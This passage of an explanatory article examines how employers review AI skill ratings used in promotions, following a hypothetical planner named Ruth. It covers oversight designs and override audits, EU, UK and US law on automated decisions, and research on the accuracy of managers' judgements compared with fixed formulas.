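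The screen should also show what the rating is based on. A reviewer learns much less from "2.0" alone than from "1 from six documents, 4 from Ruth, 3 from colleagues". The EDPS recommends showing a plain-language explanation of each result and a confidence score, and hiding sensitive data unless the reviewer needs it. Gray and Rice say employers should label AI-written summaries so that reviewers don't mistake them for a colleague's opinion.

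The time needed to review AI ratings is easy to underestimate. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 people with grading experience to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking everything again themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. The workshops explored how people approach oversight and did not measure how many errors they catch. The participants could also compare the answers with a sample solution, which a manager judging a year of someone's work does not have.

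The EDPS suggests that reviewers have a maximum caseload per shift and no other duties during a review. A manager who assesses a team once a year doesn't review cases in shifts, but the employer can still limit the number of cases due in one week.

A competent reviewer knows how the software fails. The EDPS wants training to use real failure cases and cover automation bias, and it suggests occasionally testing reviewers without the system's help. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI may, over time, lose the expertise they need to oversee it. For example, a manager who has edited AI appraisals for five years may no longer be good at assessing an employee without AI.

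Reviewers also need the power to override a rating without being penalised for it, including the rating of someone the software has already screened out. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025) summarises the EDPS's position as being that reviewers need authority to act independently without fear of repercussions. Penalties can be subtle. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly. A form can also penalise overrides by requiring three paragraphs to change a rating but only one click to accept it.

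The obvious remedy is to ask overseers for a short reason whether they accept or reject the AI's rating. Two groups in the workshops by Faas and colleagues instead left out the accept-or-reject choice for each test, so that overseers would not feel they had to re-mark every test. That makes sense if checking a selection is enough. But in a promotion round, where every candidate has a lot to lose, the employer needs to know that someone considered each case.

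### Four ways to combine the two judgements

The FPF leaves the choice of oversight model to the employer. Four common arrangements are meant to catch different errors and take different amounts of time. To compare them roughly, suppose an employer reviews 200 people. A manager needs 30 minutes to rate someone from scratch and 10 minutes to check or compare an AI rating. The software flags 15% of ratings for a full review, and a panel of five spends five minutes on each person.

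| Arrangement | Error it is meant to catch | Error it can miss | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager rates first, then sees the AI rating | Deference to the software | Anything both overlook | 133 hours |
| The manager sees the AI rating from the start | Obvious gaps and mistakes | Plausible wrong ratings | 33 hours |
| A person reviews only uncertain or disputed cases | Errors that the software or the employee flags | Confident errors that nobody disputes | 20 hours |
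| A panel compares ratings across teams | Uneven standards between managers | People missing from the list | 83 hours, plus the first ratings |

When managers rate employees before seeing the software's ratings, the software cannot influence their first judgment. A large gap between the two ratings then shows that the manager or the software has missed something. The manager may, for example, never have considered promoting a quiet employee whom the software rates highly. The system has to save both ratings, or a manager can hide the disagreement by changing his own to match. The employer also needs a rule for handling disagreements, since a manager prone to algorithm aversion will otherwise keep his first rating.

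Showing the AI rating from the start saves most of that time. It can also remind a manager of work from early in the year. Ruth's manager would probably notice that half her refits are missing. But he might not question a rating of 3 for someone who deserves a 4, since the rating looks reasonable and he hasn't formed his own view.

In selective review, people focus on the ratings that the software is least certain about or that an employee disputes. Participants in the grading workshops moved towards this approach after giving up on checking everything. They proposed reviewing borderline cases, answers with zero or full marks, and answers where the AI was least confident. They also discussed choosing the tests that were easiest or most fun to check, which is a good reason for the employer to choose instead.

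Selective review could miss Ruth's low rating. The software may assign it high confidence because it finds the same few documents every time, and she can't dispute a rating she doesn't know about. The employer could send a reviewer every rating based on little evidence, along with a random sample of the rest.

The choice of who gets careful review can also favour people who already score well. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK regulator ICO, describes recruitment in which a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's score, profile and responses, while another candidate is rejected for a low score at the click of a button. A promotion round could easily work the same way, with reviewers carefully discussing the top ten candidates and not discussing the other thirty at all.

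A panel is meant to make managers apply the same standard. It can notice that everyone at one site has a 4, or that one manager corrected a planner's thin record and another did not. The EDPS recommends that more than one person check high-stakes decisions independently, with a documented way to break ties and a record of how often they disagree. Panel members should therefore write down their views before the meeting, or they may follow the most senior person. Someone must also be accountable for the result, because a panel can create the same gap in responsibility that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example.

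An employer can use different arrangements for different decisions. Reviewing a few uncertain cases may be enough for course suggestions. The extra hours needed to rate first and then hold a panel are easier to justify for promotions.

### Reasons, notice, appeal and audit

The reviewer should record the AI rating, the final rating, the evidence consulted and the reason for keeping or changing the AI rating. The ICO asks organisations to log overrides with reasons and to record what reviewers considered. A specific note such as "Four refits missing from the records, completion dates checked" can support an appeal and helps the people who maintain the software, while "Manager disagrees" is of little use later.

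Gray and Rice say that employees should receive notice before or when an AI system begins to affect their evaluation. The notice should explain in plain language what data the system uses, how its results affect the decision, how much human review there is and what rights the employee has. Under this proposal, Ruth should receive notice well before the promotion round, by the time the software first selects which courses and vacancies to show her.

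An appeal should go to someone who did not make the first decision and who can look at new evidence. It also has to be quick, because, as Gray and Rice warn, a delay in human review can make a reversible action irreversible. If Ruth wins her appeal a month after a colleague has started the job, the employer can correct her record but probably can't give her the job.

Finally, the employer compares outcomes by group. Gray and Rice mention the four-fifths rule, a statistical screen for groups whose success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. Suppose 12 of 60 employees over 50 (20%) reach the shortlist, compared with 45 of 150 younger employees (30%). The ratio is 0.67, which calls for a closer look but does not prove discrimination.

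The employer should calculate this ratio from the AI ratings alone and again after the managers' changes. If it was 0.9 before review and 0.67 afterwards, the managers' changes widened the gap. Without both figures, the employer might spend months correcting software that did not cause the problem.

### Ruth's promotion round

Suppose Ruth's employer needs a head of refits. The post requires level 3 in project management, and 40 employees are interested.

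In a weak version of the procedure, the policy says AI supports the decision and HR makes it. The software, which nobody has tested on field staff, hides everyone below level 3 and sends an HR specialist a ranked list of the remaining 14 people, with a button to approve it. She has several more lists to finish that afternoon, so she reads the first few profiles, finds them plausible and clicks the button. The system records 14 human reviews and no overrides. Ruth receives a message that other candidates matched the role more closely. The message doesn't mention an AI rating, so she doesn't know there is one to appeal.

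A strong version of joint review starts months earlier with a shadow test that compares the software's ratings with managers' ratings. Managers rate field planners more than a level higher than the software does, but the two nearly agree on office staff. Work simulations support the managers' ratings. The employer therefore bans any cut-off based on the software's rating and requires a full review of every field employee. Ruth receives her rating in advance, with an explanation and an invitation to add evidence.

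Ruth's manager rates her 4 before he sees the AI rating, citing four refits that he says finished on time. He then sees the AI rating of 2.0 and the scores behind it: 1 inferred by the software, 4 from Ruth herself and 3 from her colleagues. Because the two ratings differ by two levels, a second reviewer from another site joins the review. If the second reviewer leaves out the inferred score and keeps the other weights, her level becomes (0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 3) / 0.4 = 3.5. He doesn't simply accept this, because Ruth's self-rating now carries half the weight. He checks the completion dates and costs, finds that one refit finished late, and agrees with the manager on level 3.

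The panel then looks at planners from all sites. It finds another planner with equally thin records, whose manager had accepted the software's rating, and sends that planner's case back for review. Ruth joins the shortlist.

Ruth may still not get the job. The panel may prefer a candidate who has run a larger programme, and a careful review cannot give her the experience she missed while the software kept such vacancies from her.

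### What an override log can reveal

If the log shows no overrides, the software may have been right every time, or the HR specialist may not have checked the ratings. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists the frequency of overrides and the rate of error detection as measures to track. To calculate the detection rate, the employer needs cases in which it already knows that the rating is wrong.

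Suppose Anna and Ben work in HR and each review 500 AI ratings. Both override five, and all ten overrides are correct, so both have an override rate of 1%. The employer then plants 20 wrong ratings among each reviewer's cases. Anna catches 16 and Ben catches two. If they catch real errors at the same rates, Anna's 500 ratings probably contained about 5 / 0.8, or six, errors, and Ben's about 5 / 0.1, or 50, of which he missed 45. These estimates are rough because 20 test cases are few, and they hold only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

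The EDPS recommends planting such anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. The ICO suggests a similar exercise with deliberately misleading information, which it calls mystery shopping. The employer should also plant some correct ratings that look odd, since a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would otherwise get a perfect score.

Planted cases are harder to use with line managers, who would notice an invented member of their own team. The employer could instead show a manager a false rating for a real employee and restore the true one before it has any effect. The EDPS accepts such tests only when they do not affect individuals or harm reviewers' performance. It also wants failures to lead to a review of the whole system rather than a search for a scapegoat. For example, a warning letter to Ben would not fix the problem if he missed 18 planted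 errors because he had two minutes per case.

If the log shows who changed which rating, in which direction and why, it can also reveal, for example, that a manager raises ratings mainly for people at his own site. The ICO advises organisations to have a way to re-examine a rogue reviewer's decisions. Auditors also need to look at ratings that nobody changed. The EDPS suggests sampling perhaps 10% of the logs, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

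An employer should be careful about turning the override rate into a target. Reviewers who must change 5% of ratings will change 5%, whether or not those ratings are wrong. A high rate can mean that the software is faulty, not that supervision is good. If 30 managers give "site work not recorded" as their reason in the same round, the employer needs to repair the software or stop using it for field staff. The EDPS likewise says that a system that needs frequent human correction to work properly should not be in use until its developers have fixed it.

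## What the law counts as a human decision

An employer's policy that managers decide on promotions does not settle how the law treats an AI rating. Some laws apply only if software made the decision without a person, and some of these specify what the person must have done for the decision to count as human. Others apply to certain uses of AI, such as ranking employees for promotion, even if a person makes the decision. A careful review by a manager may therefore exempt the employer from one law but not another.

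### Decisions based solely on automated processing

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and its effect is serious enough.

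Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) explains that the EU's Court of Justice first interpreted this article in December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Lawyers usually call the judgment SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

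The Court rejected this argument, and employers and HR vendors could make a similar one about a skill level. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that the calculation was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

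The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally couldn't explain the score, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

Under the ruling, the decision occurs when the score is calculated, which is earlier than most people would place it. The automated decision already exists when a bank employee opens the file, and the employee's signature doesn't make it less automated. The bank can change the legal position only by relying less on the score.

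Article 22 amounts to a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

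Employers would find the contract and consent exceptions hard to use for promotions. A company that has always used panels would struggle to show that it needs automated decisions. Consent has to be free, and an employee who wants a promotion may not feel free to refuse.

### Applying SCHUFA to a promotion score

Ruth, the warehouse planner with few digital records, has an AI rating of 2 for project management. In the weak version of her promotion round, the software hides the 26 of 40 candidates rated below level 3, and no person considers them. Under the Court's reasoning, their exclusion looks like a decision based solely on automated processing, even if a panel carefully discusses the remaining 14.

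If the panel instead sees all 40 candidates and their scores, what matters is how strongly it draws on the scores. If it shortlists only one of the 26 people below level 3, it has followed the software in 25 of 26 cases (96%), which is close to "almost all". If it shortlists nine of them, it has followed the software in 17 cases (65%), and the score is harder to describe as decisive.

Even 96% would not prove that the panel relied on the score, because the panel and the software might have reached the same conclusions independently. The employer could test this by giving a second panel the same files without the scores. If the second panel also rejected about 25 of the 26, the score probably made little difference. Without this comparison, the employer could only assert that the panel made up its own mind.

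It is unclear whether courts would apply SCHUFA to promotion. Lawyers expected the ruling to matter outside banking, as the title of Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* indicates. But the case involved three separate parties, while an employer often runs the vendor's software on its own data and with its own settings. Such an employer can't claim as easily as a bank that it doesn't know how a rating was produced, so there is less of a gap in protection for a court to close. However, the Court based its broad reading of "decision" on the wording of the article and used the gap only as further support.

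The judgment also leaves open how much reliance counts as "strong" and whether a missed promotion affects someone as seriously as a refused loan. The GDPR's preamble mentions performance at work among the things profiling can evaluate, and gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, but it doesn't mention promotion. A lost promotion can reduce someone's income for years, which is a strong argument for including it. The argument is weaker for a single course or vacancy that the software never shows Ruth, although missing several of these may keep her from being promoted.

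The wording of Article 22 may also change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026), a later draft compromise among national governments appeared to drop the change, though that draft was a negotiating text and not law.

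### What the person has to do

Employers could easily avoid a rule against "solely" automated decisions if one click by a manager counted as human involvement. The UK and California both address this by defining human involvement, though one definition is much more detailed than the other.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test has to consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations about it. Until they do, employers have to rely mainly on guidance from the regulator, the ICO. In the ICO's example, a hiring manager rejects a low-scoring candidate with one click, which probably would not count as meaningful involvement.

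The Act also made the test matter less. UK employers may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided they tell the person and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. If Ruth's employer fails the test, it can usually keep using the software as long as it gives her these safeguards.

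California's rules on automated decision-making, which its privacy regulator adopted under the state's consumer privacy act, also cover employees. They apply to significant decisions, including promotion, pay and dismissal, if technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must meet three requirements:

- know how to interpret and use the technology's output
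- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Applied to the people who might review Ruth's rating, the requirements give different results:

| Reviewer | Can interpret the rating | Analyses it with other evidence | Can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR specialist who reads a few profiles and approves the list | Perhaps | No | Yes |
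| Manager who checks the refit records but needs a director's consent to change a rating | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewer from another site who checks dates and costs and can correct the level | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the reviewer from the other site clearly meets all three. The manager in the second row may do the most careful work, but the director has the authority, so the director would have to examine the case too.

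If nobody meets the requirements, a business covered by the act must give notice before using the technology, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The three requirements are more precise than the British test, but they don't cover the reviewer's caseload, her independence, or how often she disagrees with the software. A reviewer who studies every file and changes nothing could meet all of them. Under SCHUFA, the test is how much the score determines the outcome, so the same reviewer could count as the decision-maker in California but as merely confirming an automated decision in the EU.

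California's test may reward good paperwork, because an employer can document a reviewer's training and authority more easily than her thinking. A test based on outcomes could instead penalise an employer whose software is accurate, because competent reviewers would have little reason to change its ratings.

### Weighing a score in New York City

Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. The law covers a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. It applies only when the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion. It doesn't cover decisions on pay or dismissal.

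The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where an employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law does not cover a score that counts for less than the manager's opinion and does not overrule it.

Weights are a poor guide to influence. Suppose an employer scores candidates out of 5 and gives the AI rating the lowest weight of three criteria:

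| Criterion | Weight | Ruth | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rating | 30% | 2 | 5 |
| Manager's rating | 35% | 5 | 4 |
| Interview | 35% | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted average | | 3.75 | 4.30 |

Ruth would lead by 4.5 to 4.0 without the AI rating, but she loses by more than half a point when it is included. The AI rating determines the result because the two candidates differ by three points on it and by at most one on anything else. This will happen often when managers rate nearly everyone 4 and the software uses the whole scale.

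Ruth could argue that the AI rating overruled the other criteria. The employer would reply that it only averaged the rating with them, as its procedure prescribes. An employer that uses no fixed weights is even harder to challenge. It can say that its panel treats the score as advisory, one factor among many, and an outsider would have difficulty showing otherwise because only the employer knows how the panel used the score. The word "advisory" has no legal effect of its own, but the employer makes the first judgement about whether the law applies.

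The employer has a reason to decide that the law does not apply, because using a covered tool requires it to have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of the results and notify the people concerned in advance. The audit compares selection rates or scores between groups. An employer can avoid this comparison by giving the score a low official weight, without reducing the score's effect on who gets promoted.

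### Uses that count as high-risk whoever decides

Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended use matters more than who makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment. For existing staff, it also covers systems intended to:

- make decisions on working terms, promotion or termination
- allocate tasks on the basis of behaviour or personal traits
- monitor and evaluate performance or behaviour

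Software remains in this category even if people can override it. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for companies applying the Act, describes a tool that ranks job candidates for recruiters. The recruiters may review, override or supplement its recommendations, but the Commission still classifies the tool as high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decision.

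The examples for existing workers follow the same logic. One is a law firm's system that scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails, then uses the score to allocate client matters. It is high-risk because the work associates receive affects their later careers. Another system sets ride-hailing drivers' pay. People formally oversee it, but in practice the algorithm alone sets pay, and appeals rarely succeed. The examples are guidance, and a court could read the Act differently.

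Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems that don't materially influence decisions. These include systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions or do preparatory work. In the Commission's example of improving finished work, managers at a consultancy write promotion reports, assign the ratings and make recommendations. An AI system then improves the language and flags potentially biased wording, and the managers check the result.

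An employer would have a much weaker claim to this exemption if a manager pasted notes into a chatbot and received a complete appraisal, because the manager would not have finished the evaluation before using the chatbot.

The exemptions never apply to a system that profiles people. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes automated evaluation of performance at work, so skills inference will usually count as profiling. An employer therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by calling Ruth's level of 2 "preparatory". A monthly attendance report, which the Commission exempts, differs because it only arranges entries that employees made themselves and doesn't score anyone.

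The profiling rule matters only for systems in a high-risk category, and not every system that rates employees is in one. The Commission excludes a system that measures progress in voluntary training from quiz results and course completions, as long as it gives feedback only to the employee. A system that suggests courses to Ruth based on her emails and documents is less certain to be excluded, because it evaluates records of her work. If HR later shows the level to a promotion panel, the argument that the system serves only her development fails. An employer that starts using a low-risk system for a high-risk purpose can also take on the legal duties of a provider, the company that places a system on the market.

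For a related reason, Gray and Rice criticise a simple division of uses into high and low risk. They argue that many "low risk" uses, such as Ruth's course suggestions, can shape significant decisions later.

### What the AI Act requires of employers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not require a person to decide each promotion. Under the AI Act, an employer could let the software decide under supervision, but the employer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR.

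The employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it starts using a high-risk system at work, and tell individuals when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person seriously harmed by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because of these duties, Ruth could learn that her rating exists and challenge it.

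Good explanations may be hard to give. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for companies that build recruitment software. They focused on systems that use another company's language model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up shortlists. The software company may not be able to get the technical information it needs about the model, and the employer then struggles to oversee the system.

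The paper illustrates its checklist with a simplified example and leaves empirical evaluation to later work. It deals with recruitment, but the same design requirements apply to promotion software, and a vendor that builds its promotion tool on someone else's model would face the same problem.

The original Act would have applied these high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but employers now have more time to prepare. On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on new fixed dates (Digital Policy Alert). According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the change took effect in July and moved the duties for listed uses to 2 December 2027. Ruth's employer can therefore run another annual promotion round before it owes her a notice under the AI Act, though the GDPR already applies.

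Illinois takes a simpler approach. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and has required them to notify employees of its use. The rule covers promotion, discipline, discharge and selection for training. A manager's approval is no defence in itself, because the rule concerns the effect of using AI. Because it covers training, it is one of the few rules that could apply to Ruth's missed courses, but she would have to link them to a protected characteristic such as age, and thin records alone would not be enough. More state rules are coming, and Gray and Rice count California, Colorado and Connecticut among the states with emerging frameworks.

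### Platform workers and the right to a human decision

EU law is strictest for people who find work through apps. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that "take or support" decisions with a significant effect on workers. These decisions include access to training and "promotion or its equivalent". A score that supports such a decision is covered even if the platform calls it advisory.

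The directive requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account or contract, or any other decision of equivalent detriment. Promotion is not on this list, so a platform may automate promotion decisions, subject to the directive's other duties and to the GDPR.

Some of those duties would answer objections that unions raise against advisory ratings in ordinary companies. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee the systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision. The directive protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing this work. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate the effects of individual decisions and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation.

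The platform must also tell workers the main parameters of its automated decisions and their relative importance, and explain any decision that a system took or supported. A worker can ask for a review and must receive a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. Ruth works for a retailer, so the directive gives her none of these rights, although a software rating may affect her career just as much.

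Many platform workers are still waiting for them too. A directive generally has to become national law before workers can enforce it against a private company, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the necessary laws. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) counted only three countries that had done so and eight, including Germany, that had not published a draft. Lithuania joined Estonia, Italy and Slovakia by the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), and a few other countries had put parts of the directive into law. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged the remaining governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*. If they don't, the Commission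 can take them to court, where they risk fines, but this can take years.

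## How accurate AI ratings and managers' judgements are

A law can require an employer to have Ruth's rating reviewed by a competent person who has the power to change it. Whether the review makes the rating more accurate depends on how well the reviewer judges people and how accurate the rating already was.

Researchers test accuracy by comparing ratings with later outcomes, such as job performance or promotion, or with experts' scores for the same people. They usually express the result as a correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they line up perfectly. Correlations in this field are modest. If a rating correlates at 0.28 with later performance and both follow a bell curve, the higher-rated of two people picked at random will turn out to be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a correlation of 0.44, the figure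 is almost 65%.

### How much of an appraisal comes from the rater

An appraisal score reflects both the employee's work and the rater's habits. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) set out to measure how much each contributes, using two datasets covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Seven people, including two bosses, two peers and two subordinates, rated each manager on three aspects of performance.

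Scullen and colleagues used two raters in each position to separate five influences that a single appraisal mixes together: the manager's general level of performance, the manager's performance on the particular aspect, the rater's personal tendencies, the rater's position in the organisation, and random error. If one boss marks a manager high on everything and the other boss does not, the gap points to personal tendencies. If both bosses agree with each other but not with the two subordinates, position probably matters. The raters gave these scores to help the managers develop, so the results may not fully apply to appraisals that set pay, where raters have other motives.

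Researchers disagree about whether a rater's position, as boss, peer or subordinate, affects the rating. An earlier analysis, which Scullen and colleagues extended, concluded that two peers agree with each other no more than a boss and a peer do. *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* disputes this. If position matters, a promotion panel made up only of bosses lacks something that peers and subordinates know. Otherwise, the employer just needs more raters, whatever their position.

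Some researchers put the reliability of performance ratings at 0.52, which would mean that 48% of the variation in ratings comes from the rater and other noise. That estimate treats every difference between raters as error. Critics object that two raters may have seen different parts of the job, as a site foreman and a finance manager rating Ruth would have.

Averaging several ratings reduces the noise. With k independent raters whose individual reliability is r, the reliability of the average is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). If r is 0.52, the average has a reliability of 0.68 with two raters and 0.76 with three. The formula assumes that the raters do not confer.

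### Women's "potential" ratings at a retail chain

Promotion usually depends on a forecast as well as on past work. *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2022) examined such forecasts in 2009–2015 records of 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Every year, supervisors scored each subordinate from 1 to 3, separately for past performance and future potential. The two scores together placed the person in one of nine boxes, and the company didn't show employees the result. An extra point for potential predicted a bigger rise in the chance of promotion than an extra point for performance.

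| Outcome | Women compared with men |
|---|---|
| Highest performance rating | 7.4% more likely |
| Lowest potential rating | 12% more likely |
| Middle potential rating | 15% less likely |
| Highest potential rating | 28% less likely |
| Promotion | 13% less likely |

Women's lower potential ratings account for up to half of the gender gap in promotions. Their later contributions did not justify these lower ratings. Among people with the same performance and potential ratings, women received higher performance ratings than men at the next evaluation and were less likely to leave. Supervisors still gave them lower potential ratings the following year. Benson and colleagues also used changes in the number of openings to identify people who narrowly won promotion, and found that the women in this group later outperformed the men.

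One partial explanation, based on suggestive evidence, is that men were more likely to leave after missing a promotion, and supervisors seem to have given higher potential ratings to people they feared losing.

The study's weak point is that it also measures later performance by supervisors' ratings. The researchers therefore looked at a subset of sales workers with detailed sales figures, and women again did better. They also could not observe promotion offers, so they could not rule out that some women had turned jobs down. The promotion gap remained large among older workers and for promotions that did not require a move, so childcare probably does not explain most of it. The study covers only one company, but it examines promotions of existing staff, which is rare in this literature.

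Biased ratings of potential can still help predict performance. When Benson and colleagues simulated promotions that ignored both potential ratings and gender, the gender gap in promotions nearly disappeared, but the people promoted had lower predicted performance. Raising the potential ratings of women with the highest performance score closed the gap and improved predicted performance. Benson and colleagues warn that supervisors might respond to such a rule by marking women down further.

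An AI system trained to reproduce these potential ratings would probably learn both the useful information and the bias in them. If the same supervisors reviewed its ratings, they would be unlikely to notice an error they share.

### Fixed rules compared with expert judgement

Someone who observes employees well may still be poor at combining the observations into one decision. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, examined this step by pooling 25 samples from 17 earlier studies of workers and students. In each study, a formula, sometimes just an average, turned test scores, interviews and exercise results into a prediction. Experts also made predictions, either by weighing the material in their heads or by discussing it as a group. The experts had all the information the formula used, and often more.

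For the work outcomes, the correlations with what happened later were:

| Outcome | Samples | Expert judgement | Fixed rule | Fixed rule, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

When researchers fit a formula to one group of people, it partly fits that group's quirks, so it works less well on the next group. The last column corrects for this. The strictest estimate shows how well the formula should work on new people.

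The fixed rule predicted job performance clearly better than experts did on either estimate. For advancement, the outcome closest to promotion, its advantage disappears on the strictest estimate. The advancement evidence is also limited because two of the five samples measured "potential for advancement" rather than actual promotion. The evidence for fixed rules is therefore strong for predicting job performance and much weaker for predicting advancement, although experts did not outperform the rule on any of the three outcomes.

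The pattern extends beyond employment. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that rules were on average about 10% more accurate than human judgement. Rules did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

Experts predict less accurately than formulas mainly because they are inconsistent. Researchers can work out how much weight an expert gives each piece of evidence on average, and apply those weights in the same way to everyone. The resulting formula tends to predict better than the expert it copies. Ruth's manager, for example, may excuse her late refit because he remembers the difficult site, but count a similar delay against someone he knows less well. Such exceptions occasionally reflect real insight, but in the research Kuncel and colleagues review,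 experts typically add very little or no insight beyond a good formula.

The true gap may be larger than the table shows, because success is often measured by supervisors' ratings, and noise in those ratings makes every predictor look weaker. Statisticians correct for this by dividing a correlation by the square root of the outcome's reliability. In an example from Kuncel and colleagues with a reliability of 0.60, correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 become 0.32 and 0.39, so the difference grows from 0.05 to 0.07.

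Kuncel and colleagues say no published evidence supports the objection, sometimes raised by defenders of judgement, that a formula can't keep up as jobs change. They also say a formula's overall accuracy barely suffers when its weights are somewhat wrong. This is more reassuring for the employer than for an individual employee. In Ruth's case, a different choice of weights raised her level from 2.0 to 2.8, and a change of that size can decide who reaches a shortlist even if accuracy across the company stays the same.

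The larger limit is that skills inferred from emails and documents are a different kind of evidence from what these studies used. Most of the workplace samples combined assessment exercises, interviews and tests, and many assessed people for selection. A formula that gives 60% of the weight to an estimate from six documents will make the same mistake about every planner who works on site. The studies support using a fixed rule to combine good evidence, but they do not show that a rating is valid just because software calculated it.

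Kuncel and colleagues want to keep people in the process because experts are good at collecting information. They suggest that experts start from the formula's result, make only limited adjustments and record their reasons, and that the employer average the judgements of several raters.

Managers can also contribute what they know before the overall rating is calculated. Suppose the employer asks every planner's manager for a rating and gives it the same weight as each of the other three sources. Ruth's scores of 1, 4 and 3 and her manager's 4 then average 3.0, which is enough for the post she wants. Her manager doesn't need to override the result, and planners at other sites are treated the same way.

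### Recruiters who overruled a job test

Employers rarely let a formula decide alone. More often, a manager sees a score and may override it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied what happened when managers did this at 15 companies hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers could not name the job but compared it to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work.

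Applicants filled in an online questionnaire on technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and work situations. The test supplier had matched earlier answers with later performance and used the pattern to label each applicant green (high potential), yellow or red. Recruiters received the label but could ignore it.

The companies introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare hires made with and without it. People hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays are valuable in these jobs because half of the workers whose departure the researchers observed had left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training.

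Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, cases in which a recruiter hired one applicant over another with a better colour. Suppose a recruiter has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs. If she hires one green and one yellow, she makes two exceptions, because she hired the yellow over the two remaining greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six exceptions, the maximum, so her exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. Dividing by the maximum makes recruiters comparable even when they face different applicants. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

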